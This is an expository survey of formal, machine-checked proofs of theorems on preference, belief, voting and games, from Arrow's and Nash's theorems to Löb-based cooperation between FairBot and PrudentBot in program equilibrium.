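A larger flat or a better location is always an improvement. The two flats ranked 1 are equally good, and so are the two ranked 5, so an additive representation would need V₁(0) + V₂(1) = V₁(1) + V₂(0) and V₁(1) + V₂(2) = V₁(2) + V₂(1). Adding the equations and cancelling common terms gives V₁(0) + V₂(2) = V₁(2) + V₂(0). But the person prefers the large flat in the worst location to the small flat in the best one, so no additive representation exists. These preferences violate double cancellation, also called the Thomsen condition, which has the hexagon condition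 as a special case.

*A Kernel-Clean Lean Mechanization of Classical Lottery in Action* (Li, Tsetlin and Wang, 2026) presents Lean versions of two classical results about such preferences. Peter Wakker's theorem gives conditions under which an additive representation exists. Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans's theorem is that when preferences favour mixtures over extremes, the functions Vᵢ are concave, meaning that each extra unit of an attribute adds less than the one before. The Lean versions contain no `sorry`, and `#print axioms` lists only Lean's three standard axioms for the theorems that Li and colleagues audited.

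The checked versions of Wakker's theorem and the Debreu–Koopmans theorem are conditional, because each takes a hard step of the original argument as a hypothesis. For Wakker's theorem, the hypothesis `hConstruct` supplies the construction of the additive representation, which is most of the work in the proof. A companion development replaces this hypothesis with a narrower one, double cancellation across pairs of attributes, and proves the other steps from that and structural conditions such as continuity. For the Debreu–Koopmans theorem, the hypothesis `hConcAll` supplies the concavity of the individual functions, and that step remains unproved.

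Li and colleagues proved that double cancellation is necessary for an additive representation, so assuming it excludes no preference that has one. Their proof uses the same kind of cancellation as the argument about the flats.

Their abstract makes a stronger claim, that double cancellation cannot be derived from four other conditions. These are a complete and transitive ranking, restricted solvability (a change in one attribute can compensate for a change in another, within limits), the Archimedean condition (enough equal steps exceed any given amount) and tradeoff consistency (exchange rates between attributes do not depend on where someone measures them). Proving this requires a preference that satisfies all four but violates double cancellation. The example in the abstract has an additive representation, so it satisfies double cancellation by the necessity theorem.

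That example lacks a dense grid. Wakker's construction measures one attribute in equal steps, each of which exactly compensates for a fixed change in another attribute. In the example these steps are evenly spaced, like 0, 1, 2, so they leave gaps, and the four conditions alone do not provide a finer grid. A different example, with three attributes, does violate double cancellation, but Li and colleagues report that each single attribute in it can be ranked independently of the others, which is weaker than the four conditions together. Neither example establishes the claim in the abstract.

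The formalization exposed a mistake in an earlier draft. To prove that additive representations are unique up to a common scale and a separate origin for each attribute, Li and colleagues had required one fixed utility difference to equal every utility difference. Checking this condition in Lean showed that it fails even in a simple additive model with two attributes, so they replaced it with one that lets the reference difference vary.

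### De Finetti's theorem

Bruno de Finetti's theorem is about belief. Suppose someone thinks a coin is equally likely to land heads 90% of the time or 10% of the time. Their probability for heads, heads, tails is ½(0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1) + ½(0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) = 0.045, and it is the same for two heads and a tail in any other order. The tosses are exchangeable, which means that reordering finitely many of them never changes the probabilities. They are not independent, because after one head the probability of another rises from 0.5 to 0.82.

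De Finetti proved that the probabilities for any infinite exchangeable sequence are the same as if someone had first picked a distribution at random and then drawn every observation independently from it. Statisticians call such a sequence conditionally i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed). Someone who thinks the order of coin tosses carries no information must therefore have the same beliefs as someone who thinks the coin has a fixed but unknown bias. According to *Computable de Finetti measures* (2009), de Finetti proved the theorem for two-valued observations in 1931 and for real-valued ones in 1937.

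Like Cox's theorem, de Finetti's theorem can fail in a finite setting. Suppose a bag holds one red ball and one blue ball, and someone draws both in turn. Both orders are equally likely, so the two draws are exchangeable. But the colours always differ, and if the draws were independent given some unknown bias, they would match at least half the time. In Lean the observations have the type `X : ℕ → Ω → α`, with one for every natural number, so the type itself requires the sequence to be infinite.

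Freer (2026), in *Three Roads to de Finetti's Theorem in Lean 4*, proved a general version of the theorem for standard Borel spaces, which include the real numbers and most other spaces that statisticians use. This version covers a third property, contractability. A sequence is contractable if any two selections of the same length that keep the original order have the same joint distribution (*Exchangeability and de Finetti's theorem*, the project's outline). For example, observations 1, 2 and 3 must have the same joint distribution as observations 4, 7 and 20. For infinite sequences, contractability, exchangeability and being conditionally i.i.d. are equivalent, although contractability looks weaker than exchangeability because it never changes the order. The hard part is to show that a contractable sequence is conditionally i.i.d., and Freer formalized three proofs of this.

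David Aldous's proof uses forecasts based on the distant future. In a contractable sequence, observations 3 and 10 each have the same joint distribution with everything after observation 10, so anyone who knew all the later observations would make the same forecast for both. As the known observations start further in the future, the forecasts converge, by a theorem about reverse martingales, which are sequences of forecasts based on less and less information. The limit is the hidden distribution from which the observations are drawn.

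Another proof uses averages. In a contractable sequence of numbers, every observation has the same variance σ² and every pair has the same correlation ρ. The expected squared difference between the averages of two separate blocks of n observations is 2σ²(1 − ρ)/n, which shrinks to zero as n grows. A similar bound shows that the running averages converge.

The remaining proof uses ergodic theory, the study of long-run averages in systems that change over time. Deleting the first observation of a contractable sequence and renumbering the rest does not change the sequence's distribution. By the mean ergodic theorem, averages over repeated deletions converge to a quantity that further deletions do not affect.

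All three proofs end with the same argument, which extends a formula from simple events to all events. Freer, who relied heavily on Claude and GPT models, regards this as a cross-check on the separate routes. The cross-check is partial because the proofs by averages and by ergodic theory cover only real-valued observations with finite variance, so the general theorem depends on Aldous's proof. All three also use the same definitions, so a mistake in the definition of exchangeability would affect them all.

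### Aumann's agreement theorem

Axiom Math formalized a short proof of Aumann's theorem in Lean. The theorem is that if two people have the same prior and their probabilities for an event are common knowledge, those probabilities must be equal. In an example with four equally likely states, 1 to 4, event E occurs in states 1 and 4. Anna can tell only whether the state is in {1,2} or {3,4}, and Ben can tell only whether it is 4. In state 1, Anna's probability for E is 1/2 and Ben's is 1/3.

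They can disagree because Ben's probability is not common knowledge. An event is self-evident if everyone knows it whenever it occurs. *Common p-Belief with Plausibility Measures* (2025) defines a fact as common knowledge if some self-evident event that has occurred implies it. The only self-evident event here is the set of all four states. Anna's probability is 1/2 in all four, but Ben's is 1/3 in states 1 to 3 and 1 in state 4.

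If both probabilities were common knowledge, there would be a self-evident event M on which both were constant. M would consist of whole cells of Anna's information, and E would have the same probability in each cell, so the probability of E given M would equal Anna's. By the same reasoning it would equal Ben's, so the two would agree. Both steps use the same prior, and the argument fails if Anna and Ben start with different ones.

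Axiom Math's repository includes the original Lean proof of Aumann's agreement theorem by AxiomProver, the company's AI prover, and a hand-tidied version. It also has a proof for common p-belief, which replaces knowledge with belief to degree at least p. In *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, the computer scientist Aaronson asked what anyone had learned from the Lean proof, since people have understood for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior. He is right about the common prior, but the formalization contributes a precise list of assumptions and code that other proofs can reuse. The p-belief version is a better example of this than another proof of the 1976 theorem.

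### Results with no known formalization

Several of the best-known results on preference and belief may have no machine-checked proof.

| Result | Search on 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Savage's theorem | One search of preprints, no formalization found |
| Dutch book theorem | One web search, no formalization found |
| Harsanyi's aggregation theorem | One web search, no formalization found |
| Accuracy arguments | Not searched |
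| Causal, evidential and functional decision theory | Not searched |

One search per theorem is weak evidence that no formalization exists, because much Lean code is in repositories with no accompanying paper.

Leonard Savage's theorem is probably the most important of these for decision theory. Von Neumann and Morgenstern assume that the agent knows the probabilities, while Savage derives both the agent's probabilities and its utilities from its preferences between acts. The existing work on von Neumann and Morgenstern would help with the utilities. The probabilities would need new material, because Savage's are only guaranteed to add up over finitely many disjoint events, and Mathlib's measures must also add up over infinite sequences of them. The search for a formalization of Savage's theorem did turn up *Quantifying Bounded Rationality* (2025), a Lean formalization of Herbert Simon's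 satisficing, the rule of accepting an option that is good enough.

In the Dutch book theorem, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out, an agent pays qS for a bet that returns S if some proposition is true and nothing otherwise. If the agent's values of q violate the axioms of probability, some set of bets at those prices guarantees one side a loss. Suppose the agent uses q for rain and r for no rain, where q + r is not 1, and makes both bets with the same stake S. Exactly one bet pays, so the agent's net gain is S(1 − q − r) whether or not it rains. If an opponent sets S = q + r − 1, the net gain is −(q + r − 1)², which is always negative. For example, if q and r are both 0.6, the stake is 0.2 and the agent loses 0.04. This case would take only a few lines of Lean. The full theorem also has to cover the other axioms of probability, and a philosopher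 would want the converse too, that an agent whose prices satisfy the axioms is safe from such a loss.

Accuracy arguments reach a similar conclusion without bets. Someone who gives probability 0.6 both to rain and to no rain has a total squared error of 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 whether or not it rains. Giving 0.5 to each would lower the error to 0.50 in both cases. The general proof for squared error and finitely many possibilities uses the closest point in a convex set, and Mathlib already has the necessary geometry. Other ways of measuring error would take more work.

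John Harsanyi's theorem concerns a group whose members all satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms. If the group also satisfies them, and is indifferent whenever all its members are, then its utility is a weighted sum of theirs plus a constant. *Harsányi's Utilitarian Theorem* (Hänni, 2023) gives a short proof by hand and connects the theorem to agent foundations, where an agent may be made up of smaller agents. The main step is a fact of linear algebra that Mathlib already contains. A formal statement would have to specify the condition linking the group's preferences to its members', because indifference alone allows negative weights, which would mean the group could want one member to be worse off. To exclude that, the group must also favour whatever all its members favour.

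Causal and evidential decision theory each have a theorem that would be worth formalizing. Ethan Bolker and Richard Jeffrey gave conditions under which an agent's preferences fit evidential decision theory, and James Joyce did the same for causal decision theory. Functional decision theory is harder to formalize. Under it, an agent chooses an act by considering what would happen if its decision procedure, including any copy a predictor runs, gave a different output. For a fixed program, that means reasoning about an output that the program provably does not give. There is no agreed definition of such reasoning, so a formalizer would have to choose one before stating a theorem.

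## Which theorems about games and voting have been checked?

Researchers began checking theorems about voting in proof assistants well before they checked most of decision theory. In *Social Choice Theory in HOL*, Nipkow dates his first Isabelle proof of Arrow's impossibility theorem to the summer of 2002, sixteen years before the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem appeared in the same system. A voting rule turns a list of rankings into one ranking, so formalizing it requires little beyond sets and orderings, and the shortest proofs of Arrow's theorem take about a page. The theorem's fame also helped; Wiedijk formalized it in *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* because a colleague thought economists might notice. Holliday, Norman and Pacuit (2021) count Nipkow's and Wiedijk's projects as the first uses of proof assistants in voting theory.

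### Arrow's theorem and the pivotal voter

Majority voting can fail to produce a ranking at all. Suppose three voters rank three alternatives as follows.

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a | b | c |
| Voter 2 | b | c | a |
| Voter 3 | c | a | b |

Two voters out of three prefer a to b, two prefer b to c, and two prefer c to a, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Treating the cycle as a three-way tie makes the group's ranking of b and c depend on where voters place a. If the voter who ranks the options c, a, b swaps c and a, majorities rank a above b and b above c. The group then prefers b to c instead of being tied between them, although no voter has changed their mind about b and c.

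Arrow's theorem shows that no cleverer rule escapes this kind of trouble. There are finitely many voters and at least three alternatives, and a rule must give a group ranking for every possible combination of ballots (the condition Arrow adopted after Blau's correction). Voters and the group may rank alternatives as tied. The rule must meet two conditions:

- Unanimity: if every voter prefers a to b, so does the group.
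- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of a and b depends only on how each voter ranks a and b.

Any such rule has a dictator, a voter whose strict preferences the group always follows.

Nipkow and Wiedijk both formalized a proof by the economist John Geanakoplos. It starts with the extremal lemma, that if every voter ranks b either first or last, so does the group. Otherwise the group would rank some a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as some c. Suppose every voter then moves c just above a. Because b is at one end of every ballot, this doesn't change how anyone ranks b against a or c. By independence, the group still ranks a at least as high as b, and b at least as high as c, so it ranks a at least as high as c. But every voter now prefers c to a, so this contradicts unanimity.

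All the ballots start with b last, and the voters move b to the top one at a time. The group ranks b last at the beginning and first at the end. By the extremal lemma, the group never ranks b in between, so b jumps from last to first when one particular voter moves it. That voter is n(b), the pivotal voter for b.

This voter decides every pair that does not include b. Suppose n(b) prefers a to c. Moving b doesn't change any voter's ranking of a against c, so we can assume that n(b) places b between them, everyone who moved earlier places b first, and everyone else places it last. Everyone then ranks a against b as they did just before the jump, when the group had b last, so the group prefers a to b. Everyone ranks b against c as they did just after the jump, when the group had b first, so the group prefers b to c, and therefore a to c.

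The last step is to show that different alternatives have the same pivotal voter. For any a other than b and c, the voter n(c) decides between a and b, since neither is c. But the group's ranking of a and b reversed when n(b) alone changed a ballot, so n(b) and n(c) must be the same person, who decides every pair.

### Gaps in the published proofs

Geanakoplos's proof takes about a page and a half. Nipkow's version has 350 lines, plus about 100 lines of preliminary lemmas, and Wiedijk's has roughly 1,000 in Mizar, an older proof assistant based on set theory. Wiedijk spent about a week on it, including two days on a false start. The informal proof involves moving alternatives around on a ballot. Nipkow represented a ranking by giving each alternative a number, so he could place b between a and c by giving b the average of their numbers. Wiedijk didn't define the moves and proved only that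 a ballot with the required order exists.

Nipkow and Wiedijk both found that the proof of the extremal lemma doesn't guarantee that a and c are different. If the group ranks b level with a single other alternative, that alternative could be both a and c, and no voter can move it above itself. Bringing in a third alternative, d, fixes this. If the group ranks d at least level with b, d can replace a, and otherwise it can replace c. Nipkow's repair took about 20 lines. Mizar can report which steps use an assumption, and Wiedijk found that the proof uses the assumption of three alternatives in this lemma, in showing that the pivotal voters coincide, and in a step where two alternatives would be enough.

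Nipkow found larger gaps in another of Geanakoplos's proofs, which relies on a lemma called pairwise neutrality. Suppose no ballot contains ties, and the voters who prefer a to b in one election are exactly those who prefer a′ to b′ in another. The lemma is that the group then prefers a to b in the first election exactly when it prefers a′ to b′ in the second. The usual argument moves a′ just above a and b′ just below b on every ballot in the first election. Unanimity then gives a′ over a and b over b′, and the rest follows. But if b′ is a itself, moving it below b reverses the ranking of a and b on every ballot that had a above b.

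Geanakoplos's 2001 report did not cover the cases where a = b′ or b = a′. His 2005 journal version covered the case where both hold, but not those where only one does. In a 2007 textbook chapter, Noam Nisan assumed "without loss of generality" that a′ ≠ b. When Nipkow asked about the reversed pair, Nisan replied that it could not occur, but he was reading the lemma's assumption as being about one election instead of two. The lemma is true, and the missing cases can be proved using a third alternative, but the published proofs were incomplete. Richard Routley had complained in 1979 that the standard proofs were invalid. When Nipkow checked, Google Scholar showed three citations of Routley's paper and more than 5,000 of Arrow's book.

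Nipkow's formalization of this second proof also drops Geanakoplos's assumption that there are finitely many alternatives. The number of voters must still be finite, because the proof changes their ballots one at a time.

Wiedijk had more trouble with the statement than with the proof. At first he took unanimity to mean that if every voter ranks a at least as high as b, so does the group. The theorem is false under that reading, because a rule that always declares a complete tie satisfies both conditions and has no dictator. He also noticed that the theorem does not give the dictator full control. A dictator who prefers a to b forces the group to prefer a, but an indifferent dictator does not force a tie, because the rule could let a second voter decide.

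That example separates the two formal theorems. In Lean notation, with `P i a` for the number that represents how highly voter `i` ranks `a` in election `P`, and `F` for the rule, the independence conditions are:

```lean
-- Wiedijk's condition
(∀ i, (P i a < P i b ↔ Q i a < Q i b) ∧ (P i b < P i a ↔ Q i b < Q i a)) →
  (F P a < F P b ↔ F Q a < F Q b)

-- the condition in Nipkow's first proof
(∀ i, P i a < P i b ↔ Q i a < Q i b) →
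  (F P a < F P b ↔ F Q a < F Q b)
```

Nipkow's condition is shorter than Wiedijk's, and stricter when voters can be indifferent. Suppose voter 1 is the dictator, voter 2 breaks ties, and voter 2 prefers b to a in both elections. In election P voter 1 is indifferent, so the group prefers b. In election Q voter 1 prefers a, so the group prefers a. Only voter 2 strictly prefers b to a in each election, so the rule violates Nipkow's condition, but it satisfies Wiedijk's, which is the usual one. Because Nipkow's first theorem assumes the stricter condition, it is slightly weaker than Arrow's, although both formalized theorems are called Arrow's theorem and both proofs passed machine checking. Wiedijk proved in Mizar that the two conditions are equivalent without ties, so Nipkow's other version does not have this problem.

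### Strategic voting, auctions and proofs found by solvers

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem is about voting rules that choose a single winner. A voter manipulates such a rule by submitting a false ranking to get a winner they prefer. For example, suppose the alternative with the most first places wins, with ties broken alphabetically. If two voters put a first, two put b first, and a fifth ranks c, then b, then a, the winner is a. The fifth voter can make b win by putting b first. According to the theorem, every rule under which at least three alternatives can win can be manipulated unless it is a dictatorship.

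Nipkow derived the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem from Arrow's theorem. He starts with a voting rule that nobody can manipulate and uses it to build a group ranking by comparing alternatives in pairs. To compare a with b, every voter moves both to the top of the ballot without changing their order, and the group prefers whichever one wins under the rule. This ranking meets Arrow's conditions, so it has a dictator, who is also a dictator for the original rule. Nisan had called that last step obvious, but Nipkow needed a separate lemma that a winner still wins after ballots change, provided no voter moves it below an alternative they had ranked it above.

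Peter Gammie had independently proved both theorems in Isabelle by April 2007. His entry in the Archive of Formal Proofs follows Amartya Sen's 1970 book and includes May's theorem, which characterises majority rule between two alternatives.

Auctions can avoid manipulation because bidders pay money. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. If a bidder values the item at $10 and the highest rival bid is $7, any winning bid means paying $7, so exaggerating gains nothing. If the highest rival bid is $12, winning would mean paying at least $12 for an item the bidder values at $10. The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to several items by charging each winner for the loss they impose on the other bidders. Parsert and Kaliszyk's *Towards Formal Foundations for Game Theory* credits the ForMaRE project, an effort to formalize economics,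 with a formal treatment of VCG auctions.

The Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem also doesn't settle whether a rule that uses chance could do better. If ballots have no ties, electing the favourite of a randomly drawn voter cannot be manipulated, and no other lottery would be better for everyone. With ties, the natural extension is to draw the voters in random order and let each narrow the remaining candidates down to their favourites. Under that rule, another lottery can be better for everyone, as these four ballots show.

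| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1 | a and c | b | d |
| Voter 2 | a and d | b | c |
| Voter 3 | b and c | a | d |
| Voter 4 | b and d | a | c |

Across the 24 possible orders, a and b are each chosen with probability 1/3, and c and d with probability 1/6 each. Choosing a or b with probability 1/2 each would be better for everyone. Each voter would still have a 1/2 chance of a favourite, but the 1/6 chance of their worst outcome would become an extra 1/6 chance of their second choice.

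Florian Brandl, Felix Brandt, Manuel Eberl and Christian Geist proved that with at least four voters and four alternatives, no rule can be both efficient and immune to manipulation while treating all voters alike and all alternatives alike. They began with the case of exactly four voters and four alternatives. Four alternatives can be ranked in 75 ways if ties are allowed, which gives 75⁴, or about 31.6 million, combinations of ballots, though symmetry makes most of them redundant. For each combination, the unknowns are the four alternatives' probabilities of winning. Efficiency restricts these probabilities, and the ban on manipulation relates the probabilities for any two combinations that differ in one voter's ballot.

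They gave these constraints to an SMT solver, a program that determines whether any numbers satisfy a list of logical and arithmetical conditions. The solver found that none do. They then extracted a small set of contradictory constraints, and Eberl turned the contradiction into an Isabelle proof. The program that translated the voting problem into constraints could have had a bug, but the Isabelle proof starts from the definitions of the axioms, so nobody has to trust the translation or the solver.

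An induction covers larger elections. If a suitable rule existed for five voters, we could get one for four by adding a fifth voter who is indifferent between all the alternatives. That voter cannot be made better or worse off, so the four-voter rule would inherit all the required properties. Similarly, we could get a rule for four alternatives from a rule for five by having every voter rank the extra alternative last, because an efficient rule would give that alternative no chance of winning.

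A later impossibility proof of the same kind, also checked in Isabelle, uses 21 combinations of ballots. Any such proof needs at least 19, which suggests that people would have been unlikely to find it by hand.

### Games played in turns

A Nash equilibrium is a choice of strategy for each player such that nobody can do better by changing only their own. Harold Kuhn proved that a Nash equilibrium exists in every finite game where players move in turn and see all earlier moves. Backward induction finds one by working out the best choice at each final decision, then at the decisions before those, and so on to the start. Parsert and Kaliszyk credit René Vestergaard with formalizing Kuhn's theorem and Stéphane Le Roux with generalizing it. Vestergaard's proof dates from 2006 and uses Coq (now Rocq).

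Le Roux generalizes the theorem by replacing numerical payoffs with preferences between outcomes, and proves that every game with given preferences has an equilibrium exactly when no player's preferences form a cycle. The condition is necessary because if a player prefers y to x, z to y and x to z, and alone chooses among the three, that player will always want to switch. It is sufficient because finitely many preferences without cycles can be extended to a complete ranking, which allows backward induction. Players need not compare every pair of outcomes, so the theorem does not need completeness, one of the most disputed axioms of expected utility.

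*An Existence Theorem of Nash Equilibrium in Coq and Isabelle* (2017), by Le Roux, Martin-Dorel and Smaus, formalizes a related theorem in both systems. The theorem is that if one side always has a winning strategy in games that one player wins and the other loses, related games with finitely many outcomes have an equilibrium. The original proof began by extending preferences to complete rankings, a step that Le Roux and his co-authors made unnecessary by generalizing a definition. They also noticed that the theorem gives a stronger kind of equilibrium, in which no player can harm the other without also losing out.

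### Nash's theorem and the fixed-point theorem behind it

A game in which players move at the same time may have no equilibrium in definite choices. In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. Row scores 1 if the coins match and Column scores 1 if they differ, so the loser would always have won by showing the other side. John Nash proved that every finite game has an equilibrium if players may use mixed strategies, meaning that they choose among their options at random.

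The proof uses a map that shifts each player's probabilities towards options that would have done better. Let σ(a) be the probability that a player chooses a, and let A(a) be how much the player would gain by switching to a for certain, or 0 if that would not be a gain. The map changes σ(a) to

(σ(a) + A(a)) / (1 + Σ A(b)),

where the sum runs over all the player's options b. If both players of matching pennies show heads for certain, Column would gain 1 by switching to tails. The map therefore changes Column's probabilities to (1 + 0)/2 for heads and (0 + 1)/2 for tails. When both players choose at random with equal probability, nobody can gain and the map changes nothing.

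Any point that the map leaves unchanged is an equilibrium. At such a point, σ(a) · Σ A(b) = A(a) for every option a. If some gain were positive, the sum would be too, so every option the player uses would do better than the player's current average. That is impossible because the average is taken over those same options.

The last step is to show that an unchanged point exists, which follows from Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. In one form, the theorem is that any continuous map from a simplex to itself leaves some point unchanged. A simplex here is the set of all lists of n non-negative numbers that add up to 1.

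Isabelle's analysis library already had Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. According to Isabelle's *Brouwer Fixpoint*, Robert Himmelmann translated it from John Harrison's proof in HOL Light, another member of the HOL family. In *Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) could therefore apply the theorem directly, once they had shown that Nash's map is continuous and that the set of mixed strategies has the shape the theorem requires. They report that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 helped with the proofs.

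Their theorem gives every player the same set of options, because Isabelle's fixed-point theorem is easiest to apply to vectors indexed by pairs of a player and an option. This loses little generality. If one player has fewer options than another, a user can add copies of an existing option and afterwards sum the copies' probabilities, though that argument would need its own proof.

Mathlib did not include Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, so *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) proves it before addressing Nash equilibrium. Of the 4,768 lines of Lean code, 584 are in the file about Nash equilibrium and 2,600 are in the file for a combinatorial theorem by Herbert Scarf.

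Scarf's theorem replaces the continuous problem with a finite one. Each point of a grid over the simplex is labelled with a coordinate that the map does not lower. Such a coordinate always exists because the coordinates add up to 1 both before and after the map is applied. Lyu and Li group nearby grid points into "rooms" connected by "doors". Each room comes with a set of labels and is colourful if its points carry exactly those labels.

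One can find a colourful room by choosing one label and using only doors that lack just that label. Exactly one of these doors leads in from outside, and each of the others joins two rooms. A colourful room has one such door, and every other room has two or none. Someone who enters from outside and leaves each room by its other such door never revisits a room. There are finitely many rooms, so the walk must end, and it can end only in a colourful room. Lyu and Li's proof instead counts doors, and it shows that the number of colourful rooms is odd.

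As the grid gets finer, the rooms shrink, and some sequence of colourful rooms converges to a point z. Coordinates missing from the rooms' labels shrink to 0, so the remaining coordinates of z add up to 1. Because the map is continuous, it lowers none of these remaining coordinates. It cannot raise any of them either, since their total cannot exceed 1, so z is a fixed point of the map.

A game with several players needs one simplex per player, and Lyu and Li fit them all into a single larger simplex. To recover the separate simplexes, they divide each player's block of coordinates by its total. That fails when the total is 0, so they first push every point towards the centre. A textbook might skip this step, which is part of a 671-line file. Unlike the Isabelle version, their theorem lets players have different numbers of options. An audit described in Reservoir's *Game Theory Formalization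 in Lean* found no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones.

AI systems have since proved Nash's theorem in Lean from a statement that a person wrote. Morrison set it as a challenge problem in *Nash equilibrium existence theorem*, and four provers solved it between 25 May and 2 June 2026, starting with ByteDance's Seed Prover. Morrison noted that a search had found no formalization in any major proof assistant. The search missed Lyu and Li's proof, which was already under discussion in September 2025 in *Nash equilibrium in finite games (Using Brouwer fixed point)*, a thread to which Morrison, Henson and colleagues (2025) contributed.

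Brouwer's theorem itself has been formally proved in several systems. Wiedijk's list *Formalizing 100 Theorems* includes it among 100 well-known theorems, all of which have formal proofs as of November 2026. Lean's *Brouwer fixed-point theorem* lists the main systems that have it, and Morrison's *Schauder fixed-point theorem* describes the progress towards Mathlib.

| System | Brouwer's theorem |
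|---|---|
| HOL Light | Harrison's proof |
| Isabelle | In the HOL-Analysis library |
| Rocq | Available |
| Lean | Available outside Mathlib; a version for Mathlib was awaiting review in 2026 |
| Mizar | Only the two-dimensional case in 2009 |

Mathlib also lacked Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, according to Lean's *Kakutani fixed-point theorem*. The theorem extends Brouwer's to maps that send a point to a set of points, such as all of a player's best replies. Nash used it in another proof that equilibria exist.

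Lyu and Li's theorem applies only to games with finitely many options. It does not cover program equilibrium, where each player submits a computer program that can read the others' code, because there are infinitely many possible programs.

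## How are proofs about agents that read each other's code checked?

In 2004, Moshe Tennenholtz introduced program equilibrium, a Nash equilibrium of the game in which players submit programs that read each other's source code. The players might face a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with these payoffs, the row player's listed first.

| | Cooperate | Defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
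| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Suppose both players submit CliqueBot, which cooperates if its opponent's source code is identical to its own and otherwise defects. Both cooperate and score 2. A player who switches to any other program faces defection and scores at most 1, so the two CliqueBots are a program equilibrium.

CliqueBot cooperates with too few programs. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that adding a comment to one copy is enough to make the other defect. A program could instead simulate its opponent, but if both programs do this, each simulation starts another and neither finishes. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studied programs that look for a proof about the opponent.

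### FairBot and Löb's theorem

FairBot cooperates if and only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. It looks for the proof in Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard axioms for the natural numbers. Logicians can code programs and proofs as numbers, so a claim about what a program does becomes a sentence of arithmetic. FairBot's definition mentions FairBot itself, which is legitimate because the diagonal lemma lets logicians build formulas that refer to their own code.

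If everything PA proves is true, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, so Barasz and colleagues call FairBot unexploitable. It is less obvious why two FairBots must cooperate. Mutual cooperation seems consistent because each may find a proof that the other cooperates, but mutual defection also seems consistent because there would then be no such proof to find.

Vladimir Slepnev found the proof. Let A be the sentence "FairBot cooperates with FairBot", and let □A mean "PA proves A". By FairBot's definition, A holds exactly when A is provable in PA. PA proves this equivalence, so it proves □A → A, and by Löb's theorem it proves A. Each FairBot therefore finds a proof of A and cooperates.

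The sentence A amounts to a claim that A is provable. Leon Henkin had asked about sentences of this kind, and Löb published the answer in 1955. The usual proof of Löb's theorem needs three facts about □, known as the derivability conditions:

- D1: if PA proves A, then PA proves □A.
- D2: PA proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: PA proves □A → □□A.

Assume that PA proves □A → A. By the diagonal lemma, there is a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → A. PA then proves each of these lines:

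1. L → (□L → A), by the choice of L.
2. □L → (□□L → □A), from line 1 by D1 and D2.
3. □L → □A, from line 2 by D3.
4. □L → A, from line 3 and the assumption.
5. L, from line 4 by the choice of L.
6. □L, from line 5 by D1.
7. A, from lines 4 and 6.

FairBot's default action matters. By the same argument, a program that defects if and only if PA proves that its opponent will defect ends up defecting against a copy of itself.

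Unlike CliqueBots, two FairBots can cooperate without identical code, even if they are written in different programming languages. Let A be "the first FairBot cooperates with the second" and B be "the second cooperates with the first". PA proves □A → B and □B → A. If PA proves "A and B", it proves each of them separately, so B and A both hold. This reasoning can be formalized in PA, so PA proves □(A and B) → (A and B), and Löb's theorem gives "A and B".

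Two FairBots can cooperate even if they search for proofs in different theories. Barasz and colleagues give the example of a FairBot that uses PA plus the false axiom that PA is inconsistent, and still cooperates with a FairBot that uses PA plus the axiom that PA is consistent. However, a FairBot with a false axiom can be exploited. An opponent that cooperates if and only if PA is inconsistent always defects, but the false axiom implies that the opponent cooperates, so this FairBot cooperates and scores 0.

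FairBot as defined here is a formula of arithmetic, not a runnable program, because it defects only if none of the infinitely many possible proofs shows that its opponent cooperates. A runnable version, such as DupocBot, has to stop searching at some proof length, so analyzing it requires a bounded form of Löb's theorem.

### PrudentBot and the consistency of arithmetic

FairBot also cooperates with CooperateBot, which cooperates with every program, so FairBot scores 2 when it could safely defect and score 3. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and compare CooperateBot to a cold virus. Someone with a cold could cooperate with the virus by infecting their friends, and the virus could defect by mutating into something worse but almost never does. With suitable payoffs this is a Prisoner's Dilemma, yet nobody would infect their friends to repay the virus.

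PrudentBot cooperates with an opponent X if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- PA proves that X cooperates with PrudentBot.
- PA+1 proves that X defects against DefectBot, the program that always defects.

The condition about DefectBot excludes CooperateBot, but FairBot should meet it, since FairBot defects against DefectBot. PA cannot prove that FairBot does this. FairBot defects because PA has no proof that DefectBot cooperates. PA proves that DefectBot defects, so a proof that it cooperates would make PA inconsistent. Showing that no such proof exists would therefore show that PA is consistent, which PA cannot prove if it is consistent, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. The proof is easy in PA+1, which is PA with the extra axiom that PA is consistent.

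PA+1 proves that FairBot defects against DefectBot, so PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot exactly when PA proves that FairBot cooperates back. FairBot follows the same rule, so Löb's theorem again gives mutual cooperation. PrudentBot also cooperates with its own copy, because PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects against DefectBot. A version that used PA instead of PA+1 would find no such proof and would defect against its own copy.

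### Agents as modal formulas

Working through proofs like these one pair of agents at a time is slow, and modal logic offers a shortcut. It adds the symbol □ to ordinary propositional logic. Many modal systems read □p as "p is necessary" and include the axiom □p → p, since whatever is necessary is true. This axiom can't be used when □ means "provable in PA". If PA proved □A → A for every sentence A, then by Löb's theorem it would prove every sentence, including false ones.

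Gödel–Löb logic, or GL, is a modal logic for provability. Besides the laws of propositional logic, it has two axioms:

□(p → q) → (□p → □q)

□(□p → p) → □p

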